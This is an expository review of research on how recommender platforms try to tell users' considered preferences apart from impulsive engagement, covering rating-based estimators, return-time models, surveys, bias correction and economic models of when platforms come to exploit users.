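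Anwar and colleagues get more leverage by estimating everything for all users at once. They describe each user and item by a few numbers, assume that part of an item's enrichment and temptation is the same for everybody, and search for the values that best fit the data. The search minimises a weighted sum of two errors. One is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The other is a penalty for each option that the user passed over despite its having a higher estimated choice score than the option the user took. (The printed formula for this penalty has its sign the wrong way round.)

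The model also has to allow for outside options, such as studying or going to bed. The platform can tell when a user leaves for an outside option but not which one. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of these options follow a normal distribution, and that brief surveys can establish how enriching the options are on average.

A simulation tested the method on 250 items and 1,000 users who chose mostly by temptation and rated mostly by enrichment. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm recommended items for 50 rounds. The proposed recommender, which aims to maximise the enrichment of what people actually consume, gave users more enrichment than rankings by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It still did better when it had to estimate the parameters from past choices and ratings. However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the model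 assumes, so this result shows that the estimator works when the theory is true.

A second test used the MovieLens dataset, which has 32 million ratings from about 201,000 people. The dataset doesn't record which films people saw recommended but passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices from the order of the ratings. They also set λ_F to 1, reasoning that people use MovieLens to rate films rather than watch them. They then treated the resulting estimates as the truth about the users and tested the recommenders against them. Their method performed best again, but they had no independent measure of temptation, so this test can't establish whether the method recovers real temptation.

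An obvious concern is that temptation can affect ratings as well as choices. The model allows for this, which is an advantage over treating star ratings as true preferences. But the more a rating resembles a choice, the closer λ_F comes to λ_C and the larger k becomes, so small errors in either score produce large errors in u. The approach probably works better when people rate a film the next day than when they rate it as the credits roll. Anwar and colleagues say that it fits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same event.

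### Whether people come back

Agarwal and colleagues look at when users return instead of using ratings. Their theory is that a worthwhile visit keeps bringing someone back for a long time, while a "moreish" one produces only a brief urge to return.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a statistical description of events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use such processes for aftershocks. Here every session raises the rate of future visits in two ways:

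visit rate at time t = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − s)) ]

The sum runs over past sessions, at times s, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of utility. Each α is the expected number of extra visits that a session triggers, and depends on how well the session's content matched the user's impulsive or considered tastes. Each β sets how quickly its effect fades.

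In the main experiments, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is in days and both αs are 0.25, a session immediately raises the visit rate by 1 per day through impulse and by 0.25 per day through utility. The two effects are equal after about 11 hours. After a day, the impulse effect is 0.018 and the utility effect is 0.092, or five times as large. Both effects eventually trigger the same number of visits, so only their timing distinguishes them.

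Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times uniquely determine all the parameters if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions cover a wide enough range of content, and a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Most feeds violate the last condition because they react to everything a user does. A platform could perhaps meet it by partly randomising recommendations for a small share of users.

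The theorem shows that there is a fast component and a slow one. Calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption, because the mathematics would work equally well with the labels swapped.

All the tests use data simulated from the model. The estimation error falls as the difference between the fading speeds, β₁ and β₂, grows, and the error in estimating the user's two sets of tastes is very high when the speeds are equal. In the simulations, ranking by estimated utility reached the highest utility possible, while ranking by the two tastes combined reached almost half of that when the two were even slightly misaligned. The amount of data is a problem, however, because the experiment on fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues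 suggest pooling people with similar behaviour into one "super user", which would help if both their impulses and their interests were alike.

The more serious objection is that people also return out of habit. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people may return regardless of how good their last visit was. Someone who has opened the same app out of habit every morning for six years would look like a user who gets a lot of slow-fading utility from it. Agarwal and colleagues reply that studies have found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, so their method should still be a better guide than engagement on average. That seems plausible for a population, but it offers little protection to the heaviest users.

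Evidence from working platforms complicates the link between timing and value. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study of Pinterest, finds that visits back to saved posts decline steeply over the first three days. It also reports that people return to posts about home decor, health and event planning after three to six days, but to posts about finance and electronics sooner. Someone comparing laptops has a reason to return quickly that isn't impulse. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that longer sessions precede quicker returns. The median gap before the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after briefer ones. The data are observational, and heavy users presumably have both long sessions and short gaps whatever they watch.

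Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct check in *Retentive Relevance*. At Meta, they asked users in 18 countries one of three questions straight after a video, and collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. They then tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day. A model given each person's behaviour over the past 28 days, but no survey answers, was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left accuracy at 78.0%, while adding answers to a question about how likely the person was to return for similar posts raised it to 83.0%.

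If return tracked value closely, the worth-your-time answer should help predict it at least a little. The result suggests that next-day return is a poor stand-in for what users think of their time afterwards. It doesn't refute Agarwal and colleagues, because one video is a small part of a day's viewing and a single day may be too short for the slow effect they have in mind. The question that did predict return asks people to forecast their own behaviour, which they can do without approving of it, as Brown's smoker could in accurately saying that another cigarette tomorrow is very likely.

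### One signal to anchor the others

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) start from Twitter's "See less often" option on notifications, a signal whose meaning seems clear. The researchers assume that users never press it on a notification they value, and use this "anchor" to work out what clicks, replies and other behaviors imply about value.

A simplified example shows how a platform can use one rarely pressed button to separate preference from impulse. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value half of them. Users press "See less often" on 50, all of which must come from the 500 they don't value, so they complain about one in ten unvalued notifications. If users clicked on 400 of the 1,000 and complained about 14 of those, then about 140 of the 400 were unvalued and 260 were valued. A clicked notification therefore has a 65% chance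 of being valued. By the same reasoning, the 600 that users didn't click drew 36 complaints and include 240 valued ones, or 40%.

The example assumes that a notification the user doesn't value is equally likely to draw a complaint whether or not they click on it first. On Twitter this was false. People often clicked on a notification, saw that they didn't want it and then complained, so complaints were concentrated among the notifications they had clicked on. The researchers described these dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it affects, and compared three versions. The table shows each version's estimate of the probability that a user values a notification, given the behaviour in the first column. Each version starts from a probability of 0.5.

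| Behaviour | All behaviours independent given value | Network without arrows from clicking or opening to complaining | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Stay for more than 6 seconds | 0 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The zeros are negative estimates that Milli and colleagues rounded up, a sign that the first model's assumptions don't hold. The third model adds two arrows to the second, which changes a click from evidence against value to evidence for it. The anchor is the same in every model, so the answer depends on the diagram at least as much as on the button.

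The full network also requires estimates of how often people click on notifications they value and on those they don't. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users clicked on 4% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, for instance, the click rate would be 4% for notifications they didn't value and 16% for those they did.

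This step attributes all the extra clicks to value. If the algorithm had learned to pick notifications with irresistible wording, the resulting clicks would also count as value, and the estimate would again include the bias-driven component. The researchers call the step a heuristic and warn that an algorithm with a history of optimising for clicks may attract more of them for reasons other than value.

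They fitted the model to three days of notification data and found that most of its conclusions made sense. For example, a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in through the notification (0.906) and weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.641). But they had added the two arrows after an earlier version gave implausible results, so a plausible ordering is weak confirmation. They also suggest comparing the estimates with what users say in surveys that they value, which would be a stronger test.

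The choice of anchor matters too. A "favourite" is an imperfect positive anchor because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. Complaints capture only what a person consciously rejects at the time, so a clip that someone enjoys at night and regrets the next morning won't receive any, and six seconds of lingering on it will even count in its favour.

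### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Large platforms increasingly ask users directly, with a short survey after a small sample of videos. They train a model to predict the answers and use the predictions when ranking everything else.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta's earlier rules of thumb found 45.4% of the true matches, and 48.3% of the videos they flagged were correct. A model trained on the survey answers found 66.1% of the true matches, and 63.2% of the videos it flagged were correct, so more than a third were still mistakes. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's score to the ranking raised high survey ratings by 5.4%, lowered low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

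*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the short-video company Kuaishou attaches a survey to about 0.5% of views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of the surveys, which yields less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, behavioural data would swamp these answers, so Li and colleagues give the answers their own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data can't alter. They also add a training term that pushes the main ranking score of a "satisfied" video above that of a "dissatisfied" one. In a seven-day trial on two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531%, and watch time rose by 0.563% and 0.456%.

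The scarcity of survey answers is the easier problem, because a model trained on a few answers can predict satisfaction with many videos. But those predictions rely largely on behaviour. Meta's model takes as inputs the main system's predictions of actions such as likes and shares, along with some features of the content and the user. If a documentary and a cliffhanger clip have the same inputs, the model will predict the same satisfaction for both, even if surveyed viewers rated them differently.

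The wording and timing of a question also affect what it measures. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing. Li and colleagues want to capture the immediate experience, which they argue is closest to true satisfaction. They show that people who say they are satisfied also engage more than usual with the video. This is some evidence that the answers are valid, but the survey would be most useful where it disagrees with behaviour. A viewer waiting for the reveal at the end of a clip may well say yes and feel differently a minute later. Meta's question about interests has a different weakness, since a video can match someone's interests and still be one they wish they hadn't started.

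Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, add that item-by-item surveys are inherently limited because nobody can answer questions about everything they see, and the answers may not generalise. They instead had 20 young adults design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants favoured accuracy and diversity but kept some entertaining material. This method reveals priorities that no question about a single video could, although people may have better intentions when designing a feed for somebody else than for themselves.

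### What weighting and random exposure correct

People who answer surveys aren't typical users. The standard remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each answer in inverse proportion to how likely that person was to respond.

Suppose a platform sends 5,000 surveys to heavy users and 5,000 to light users. Of the heavy users, 4% answer and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the light users, 1% answer and 40% of those are satisfied. The platform receives 250 answers, of which 180 are positive, so satisfaction appears to be 72%. Weighting each heavy user's answer by 1/0.04 = 25 and each light user's by 1/0.01 = 100 gives 6,000 positive answers out of 10,000, or 60%. This is the right figure for the two groups together if the people who answered resemble the others in their group.

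Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their answers by age, region, time on the platform and past activity, then checked that the groups matched on those characteristics. Such checks cannot detect whether contented or furious people are more willing to answer than others with the same age and habits.

Weighting also can't supply answers from people the platform never asks. Kuaishou shows its survey only after a viewer has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so viewers who leave at once can't answer it. The Meta surveys in the study by Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this problem by appearing at random after all kinds of videos, including skipped ones.

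Self-selection affects ratings as well. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) models users who combine the platform's score for an item with private knowledge of their own tastes. Suppose one hotel would average 8 out of 10 across all travellers and another would average 7. If everybody books the first, but only enthusiasts who would give the second a 9 book it, the worse hotel ends up with the better rating. Schmit and Riquelme prove for a simple version of their model that a platform using average ratings can go on misleading a constant share of its users however much data it collects. The same problem applies to the enrichment–temptation estimator, since people rate only what they have chosen.

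No platform can send travellers to random hotels, though doing so would fix the hotel ratings. Schmit and Riquelme instead suggest asking guests how a stay compared with what they expected, which in their model removes the effect of private taste. They leave open whether guests could answer accurately.

Weighting and random exposure correct data bias but leave cognitive bias in place. The lurid thumbnail still attracts impulsive clicks when it is shown at random. Suppose all users see the clip at the top of a page, but only 60% see the documentary in third place. The documentary's recorded click rate is 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192. Dividing by 0.6 restores it to 0.32, and showing the two items in random places would lead to the same comparison. The clip's rate is still higher, at 0.37, because the correction recovers only total click rates and doesn't separate preference from impulse. Similarly, a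 weighted survey estimates what all users would have answered at that moment, including those whose answer would change by the morning.

### Keeping the "beneficial" biases

Some engineers doubt that removing every bias is the right aim. *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-week comparison on Tencent Licaitong, a large Chinese service that sells investment funds. The comparison was between the service's usual recommender and a policy that showed funds almost uniformly at random. The random policy produced more purchases per impression at first, then about the same number as the usual recommender.

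Liu and colleagues conclude that the random policy had removed some good biases along with the bad. They argue that a high-yield fund should naturally receive more exposure, and they give position bias as an example of a harmful bias. They propose to keep the good biases and remove the harmful ones.

The result could have another explanation. The researchers attribute the random policy's early advantage to the appeal of unexpected recommendations, and such an advantage could fade simply because the novelty wore off. Strikingly, a nearly random choice of funds ended up performing as well as a trained recommender.

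Their method estimates how much each logged example matters for removing bias, uses different cut-offs to build subsets of the data with more or less bias, and trains one model on the original data and the subsets together. They reason that a bias which improves predictions across all these versions is more likely to be beneficial, so no one has to specify which biases are beneficial. In a month-long trial, the new model increased clicks per thousand impressions by 3.75%, purchases by 7.20% and the amount of money invested by 12.11%.

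In effect, a bias counts as beneficial if it helps predict what people click on and buy. The most reliable cognitive biases would therefore pass this test. If most investors chase last year's returns, that habit will appear in every subset, and the model will keep it. The trial didn't measure whether customers made money or were content with their funds a year later, so the 12% rise in investment could have come from recommending funds that suited customers better or funds that tempted them more.

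The proposal is still right to reject equal exposure for every item as an ideal, since a recommender that showed bad funds as often as good ones would serve nobody. But "harmful" and "beneficial" have to refer to somebody's interests, and here the seller's metrics define both terms by default. A platform could instead define them by what customers say after a delay, or by how their investments perform. Either approach would need data that Liu and colleagues didn't use, and the platform would have to choose between the competing standards.

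### Language models that guess at reasons

Since 2025 researchers have also tried to get at preferences through language, in some cases by inferring motives from behaviour. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes earlier systems that estimate users' internal satisfaction with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals that would make a person's actions sensible. It objects that these systems produce numbers without explaining why a user acts. An explanation would be easier for the user to correct, but it wouldn't solve the identification problem. A language model that reads only the click log can write a fluent explanation for either split of the documentary and the clip. If it favours one, it is relying on how its training text describes people in general, which is another assumption about behaviour. The assumption may be a good one, since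 plenty of people have written about regretting a late night of short videos, but it isn't evidence about this user.

Most tests so far concern users' interests rather than their motives. *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Meta, has language models infer people's interests from their activity on a short-video platform and checks each claimed interest against that activity. The researchers compared their dataset with user surveys and tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. The models had trouble counting different kinds of engagement and attributing them to the right interest. Newer models may well do better, but a user could watch fifty videos on a subject and still wish they weren't interested in it.

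Other systems let users say what they want. *Give Users the Wheel* (2026) tests a recommender on requests such as "I want something chaotic to distract me", and reports that it matched them better than earlier methods did. One language model wrote the requests in the role of the user and another judged the results, so the test did not measure whether real users were satisfied. The sample request also shows that a stated request can express an impulse. A recommender that follows it does what the user asked, though perhaps not what the user would endorse an hour later.

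Finally, platforms can look for signs of satisfaction in what people type. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored the sentiment of programmers' messages to an AI coding tool and compared it with whether they used the tool again. The correlation was statistically significant but weak (0.15). Programmers often have to use a tool whether they like it or not, and people watching a video feed have far less reason to type anything.

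## Why do platforms come to exploit users' biases?

A company that wants to please its users can still end up exploiting them, because its logs don't distinguish what users prefer from what they do on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform that aims only to make users happy and judges their happiness by how long they stay.

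A platform can be compared to the host of a party who has to decide whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away but will keep eating if more chips arrive. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

### Two selves in one session

In the model, each user has two selves. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, so they adopt the standard of preference on reflection. Four numbers describe a session:

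- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

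The part of the session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of those items is worth v − W more than the alternative. Once the reflective self has had enough, it can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. The average number of unwanted items is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each one costs the user W, because the reflective self gets nothing from it and gives up something else to watch it. Adding the two parts together gives:

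expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The length formula is a case of e = a + b, where the wanted items are the preference component and the unwanted items are the bias-driven component. The reflective self also knows roughly what a visit is worth. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

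| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0 (19 if the user came) | 0 (−4 if the user came) |

As p rises to 0.833, sessions keep getting longer, so every change looks like a success to the platform. Above 0.833, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They connect the sudden exit with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

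A platform can't tell from session length alone whether users are better off. Sessions could average 11 items because p has risen to 0.5 and utility has fallen from 5 to 4, or because the content has become more interesting, q has risen to about 0.909 and utility has risen to 5.5. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a third party who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user's benefit would have to rely on the same behaviour, and would end up promoting the same content.

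The abrupt exit depends on the reflective self deciding whether to open the app and knowing what the user gives up by visiting. Someone who opens it out of habit might not stop at zero, and the platform could then push p well past 0.833. The model also leaves out how past use changes the amount a person needs later, which is a central feature of addiction. Both simplifications probably make it too optimistic about heavy users. Since real users differ in where they would quit, a platform would presumably see departures rise slowly, which is easier to attribute to other causes than a sudden exit.

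### When longer sessions do mean happier users

A platform sets p, q and v indirectly, by choosing features it can observe, such as the length, topic and style of videos. Each choice produces some combination of the three hidden numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can produce its content manifold. If a feed mixes several kinds of content, its p, q and v are weighted averages of the values for each kind, so a platform can reach different points on the manifold just by changing the mix of science videos and sports highlights.

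Whether engagement is a good guide to users' utility depends on which parameters change. Users stay longer and are better off if the platform finds content that raises both v and q, but if only p rises, they stay longer and are worse off. In practice the parameters probably rise together, since a gripping video is often a good one too. Suppose that v equals 1.5 + p, with W and q as before. Utility is then highest when p is about 0.68, where sessions last 12 items and utility is 9.7, nearly twice what the user would get from content with no moreishness. Sessions are longest, at 24 items, when p is about 0.93, but by then utility has fallen to zero. Following engagement would therefore help the users of a platform that started with dull content, but only until p reached about 0.68.

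Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second way doesn't depend on impulse, so ranking by engagement can serve even a user with perfect self-control badly. With p at zero, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowering v from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the session from 10 items to 20 but cuts utility from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

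They also give a condition under which maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility, which is that no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If p never exceeds m, and v always lies within d of some central value v₀, the user loses at most

2d × (length of the user's best session) + m(v₀ + d)/(1 − m)

Suppose m is 0.1, d is 0.01 and v₀ is 1.5, and the best session lasts 10 items and is worth about 5. The user can then lose at most 0.37. But if the value of items varies by 0.1 in either direction, that maximum rises to about 2.2. The condition is therefore quite strict, and a catalogue as varied as YouTube's seems unlikely to meet it.

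A platform could look for signs of where it stands by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if q is larger than p, the longest sessions are mostly ones the user wanted, and beyond some length satisfaction rises with time spent. If p is larger, satisfaction eventually falls. The platform could also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they did. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the difference, because a user who never visits has no unwanted time at all. Both checks rely on surveys, with the problems of timing and self-selection that affect those. (The same reasoning applies to autoplay and break reminders, whose effects depend on how moreish the content already is.)

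These theoretical results show what could happen, but not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. This is consistent with feeds that provide close to zero utility, but the experiments didn't measure p or q, and other explanations are possible.

### Losing users' best interests by never looking for them

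The instructional videos show that engagement can mislead a platform even when users have no weakness to exploit. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) examines a different and possibly more common case, in which the platform never learns what some of its users love.

In the model, the platform recommends two items in each round, and the user picks the better one or does something else. Popular items have the same positive average value for every user. Niche items are worth (1 − s)/s to fans, who make up a small share s of users, and −1 to everyone else. If 5% of users are fans, for example, a niche item is worth 19 to each of them. The average value of a niche item across all users is zero, the same as for doing something else. Each choice is also affected by some random variation. The platform doesn't know which users are fans and can learn this only from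 their choices.

If a popular item is worth 1, a user who sees two of them takes one 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to 76% for a user who isn't a fan and raises it to almost 100% for a fan. The platform can therefore gain at most 16 percentage points from each fan, and to find one it has to show niche items to many users who aren't fans. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows niche items to anybody. How rare they have to be depends on how patient the platform is.

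Always showing popular items is bad for users because every click counts the same, whether the item is worth 1 or 19 to them. To measure the harm, Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that begins by showing one item of each kind. After every choice, the platform updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its starting value. The table shows the effect of using this second policy instead of the first. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to the next round relative to the present one.

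| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that cares only about the present round gives up a tenth of its engagement. A patient one gives up almost none, because exploration loses it only a few clicks at the start of a much longer relationship with the user. Neither platform needs to measure utility. Besbes and colleagues then ran simulations in which the platform didn't know in advance how valuable either kind of item was. In many settings, a similar policy again gave users much more utility for a tiny loss of engagement.

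The size of the gain depends heavily on the model's assumption that the rarer fans of niche items are, the more they love those items. Fans therefore add about the same amount to average utility however few they are. They receive the whole gain, while everyone else loses slightly during the exploration. The gain would be smaller on a platform where fans liked niche items less strongly.

Users in this model always choose the option they value most, so the bias-driven component is zero and the loss comes entirely from poor learning. Evidence that engagement ranking leaves users of a real platform worse off therefore isn't enough to show that it exploits them. Poor learning and exploitation also need different remedies. More exploration would help a fan of obscure jazz, but it wouldn't help someone who can't stop watching cliffhangers, and might even make the problem worse by finding more compelling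 ones.

### A seller that can see through the gloss

In the two-selves model, a company that wanted only long sessions would behave exactly like the well-meaning one, since both would maximise session length. If the well-meaning company had better data, it would use it to serve people better. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) find in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* that what a profit-seeking company would do with better data depends on how long a bad product can keep looking good.

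In their model, a platform sells a user one of several products at a time. Each product is either good, with a value of 1, or worthless. The user learns about a product's quality only through bad news, such as a fault or a hidden charge. Only worthless products produce bad news, and they do so sooner or later unless they are "glossy", meaning that their faults are temporarily hidden. Gloss wears off at a random time, after which bad news can arrive.

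As long as there is no bad news, the user becomes more confident that the product is good. The platform charges what the user thinks the product is worth, so if the user sees a 60% chance that it is good, the price is 0.6. After bad news, the price is zero and the platform has to offer something else. The platform's income at any moment therefore equals the probability the user currently assigns to the offered product being good.

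Acemoglu and colleagues compare two situations. In the earlier one, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the product the user thinks most highly of and moves to the next whenever bad news arrives. In the later one, the platform can use data on many similar users to tell which products are initially glossy. The user knows that some products are glossy but doesn't realise that the platform can tell which.

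An example with two products shows what the platform does with this knowledge. The user gives each a 50% chance of being good, and half of all worthless products are glossy. The platform sees that product A is glossy and B isn't. In the model only worthless products are glossy, so A is certainly worthless, while the chance that B is good rises to two thirds. Suppose also that a worthless product without gloss takes a month on average to produce bad news. From the formulas in the paper, these are the chances that the user has received no bad news after six months with each product:

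| Average life of the gloss | Product A (glossy, worthless) | Product B (not glossy, probably good) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.5% | 67% |
| 20 months | 78% | 67% |

If gloss lasts half a month, the user will soon find out that A is bad, so the platform does better by offering B. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect, because the platform's knowledge helps the user avoid a bad product. What they call the manipulation effect appears if gloss lasts 20 months, because A is then the safer source of income, at least for the first nine months or so. There is a one in three chance that B is a dud, which the user would soon discover, whereas A will probably keep its reputation, and the user will pay more for it as time passes without trouble.

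They prove three results about the later situation:

- When gloss wears off fast enough, the platform's extra information raises both its profit and the user's utility.
- When gloss lasts long enough, the extra information still raises profit but lowers the user's utility and the total welfare of the two together.
- When gloss is long-lived, adding products makes the user worse off, provided that there are already enough products and the user has no strong opinions about them at the start.

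When a product's superficial appeal lasts a long time, better data harms the user, because the platform earns its money before the user discovers the product's faults. The longer that discovery takes, the more the platform gains from picking a product whose faults won't show, and the longer the user keeps paying for something worthless. The platform picks that product using data that could have served to warn the user.

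A platform with more products to choose from is more likely to exploit users' biases, because it needs only one glossy product to do so. In the example, where a quarter of all products are glossy, the chance of having at least one is 44% for a platform with two products and 94% for a platform with ten. If the gloss almost never wears off and the user has a similar opinion of all the products, the platform will offer a glossy one whenever it has one.

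The user updates beliefs correctly on every piece of news but fails to ask why the platform is offering this particular product. This weakness differs from impulse and from temptation in the enrichment–temptation model. Acemoglu and colleagues note that fully rational users could treat any offer other than the best-regarded product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform then couldn't use its information. Thinking harder about the product itself wouldn't protect users, because the reflective self is the one that is misinformed. If surveyed while the gloss lasted, these users would say they were satisfied.

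Acemoglu and colleagues give the examples of mobile games that attract players with polished graphics and easy early wins before selling them extras, and social media platforms that show catchy content early on and earn money from advertisers. The model fits some of these cases better than others. A misleading thumbnail loses its gloss a few seconds after the click, so a platform that depends on people continuing to watch should use better data to remove such thumbnails. A platform that earns money from each click has no reason to remove them, because a few seconds of gloss are enough. A channel that sells useless supplements could stay glossy for years. If the model is right, better data might reduce clickbait and still increase the reach of bad health advice.

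Whether the platform exploits users depends on how long gloss lasts, which nobody seems to have measured. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues call for empirical work and leave open whether users would learn to be suspicious in time. They also say the main results hold if the platform makes some errors in detecting gloss, which matters because real platforms would make many.

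### Does losing users' trust hold a platform back?

Both models include some punishment for a company that goes too far. The user with two selves quits, and the buyer of glossy products eventually gets bad news. So it would be reasonable to hope that a company that plans for the long term will behave well on its own.

*Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022) tests this idea in a simulation of a film service. The simulation has 610 customers, based on real ratings from the MovieLens site, and 9,742 films, each with a random profit margin. In every round, the service recommends ten films to each customer, ranked by a weighted sum of the customer's predicted rating and the service's profit. A customer who watches one of them is satisfied if it is among the best quarter of the films they haven't yet seen. The customer's trust is the share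 of their experiences so far that were good, with very good and very bad ones counting for more. In the basic version, trust is also the probability that the customer accepts a recommendation in the next round.

At first, ranking by profit alone and ranking by an even mix of profit and customers' predicted ratings earned the most. Then customers stopped accepting the recommendations. After 1,000 rounds, ranking by profit alone had earned about 26% less in total than ranking by predicted ratings alone. But the two mixed rankings, which gave ratings 90% and 50% of the weight, had earned about 20% more than ranking by ratings alone.

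Trust only partly restrains the service in this simulation. The most profitable policy still recommends some films because of their margins, but not so many that customers notice and leave. A manager who looked only at cumulative profit would have judged the two mixed rankings equally good, even though trust was much lower under the even mix and was declining. A short trial would have been more misleading, because it would have favoured the policies that were using up trust the fastest. This could be a large part of how exploitation happens in practice, since the damage takes hundreds of rounds to show and companies often choose between rankings using tests that last a few weeks.

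The simulation probably makes pure profit-seeking look worse than it would be, because the profit margins are unrelated to customers' tastes, so ranking by profit is the same as recommending films at random. On the other hand, the service has no competitors, so unhappy customers can watch less but can't switch to another one. When Ghanem and colleagues let customers see each other's experiences on social media, trust rose faster under good policies and fell faster under bad ones.

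A more basic limitation is that these customers know how good a film was as soon as they have seen it. Sellers lose trust only over problems that people notice. A buyer of a glossy product notices nothing wrong and trusts the seller more each month for as long as the gloss lasts. Someone who scrolls too long on impulse may notice and regret it, but the Meta surveys by Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that regret doesn't reliably keep people from returning the next day.

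### Where competition helps, and where it fails

If one platform exploits users, a rival could win them over by treating them better. The two-selves model gives a rough idea of how much this would help. With v at 1.5 and q at 0.9, a better alternative that raises W from 1 to 1.2 cuts the longest session users will tolerate from 15 items to 12.5, and the unwanted part of it from 5 items to 2.5. The platform still makes sessions as long as users will tolerate, but that limit is lower, and users are better off because they could always choose the alternative.

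This works only if the alternative is good for the reflective self. If rival feeds have also made their content as moreish as users will bear, users get no more from them than they could get offline, so these rivals don't raise W, however many there are. In the model, the reflective self decides which app to open. If impulse makes that decision too, competition could reward the most moreish feed. Kleinberg and colleagues don't model rival platforms, so these points are extensions of their reasoning rather than results.

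Acemoglu and colleagues suggest helping new platforms enter the market if those platforms can credibly commit to using data differently. But their model has only one platform, and in the 2023 version they leave competition to future research. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites two theoretical models that reach different conclusions about competition. In a 2023 model by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, competition between platforms does not necessarily serve users' interests. In a 2026 model by Collina and colleagues, competing providers come close, under certain conditions, to doing what a provider on the user's side would do.

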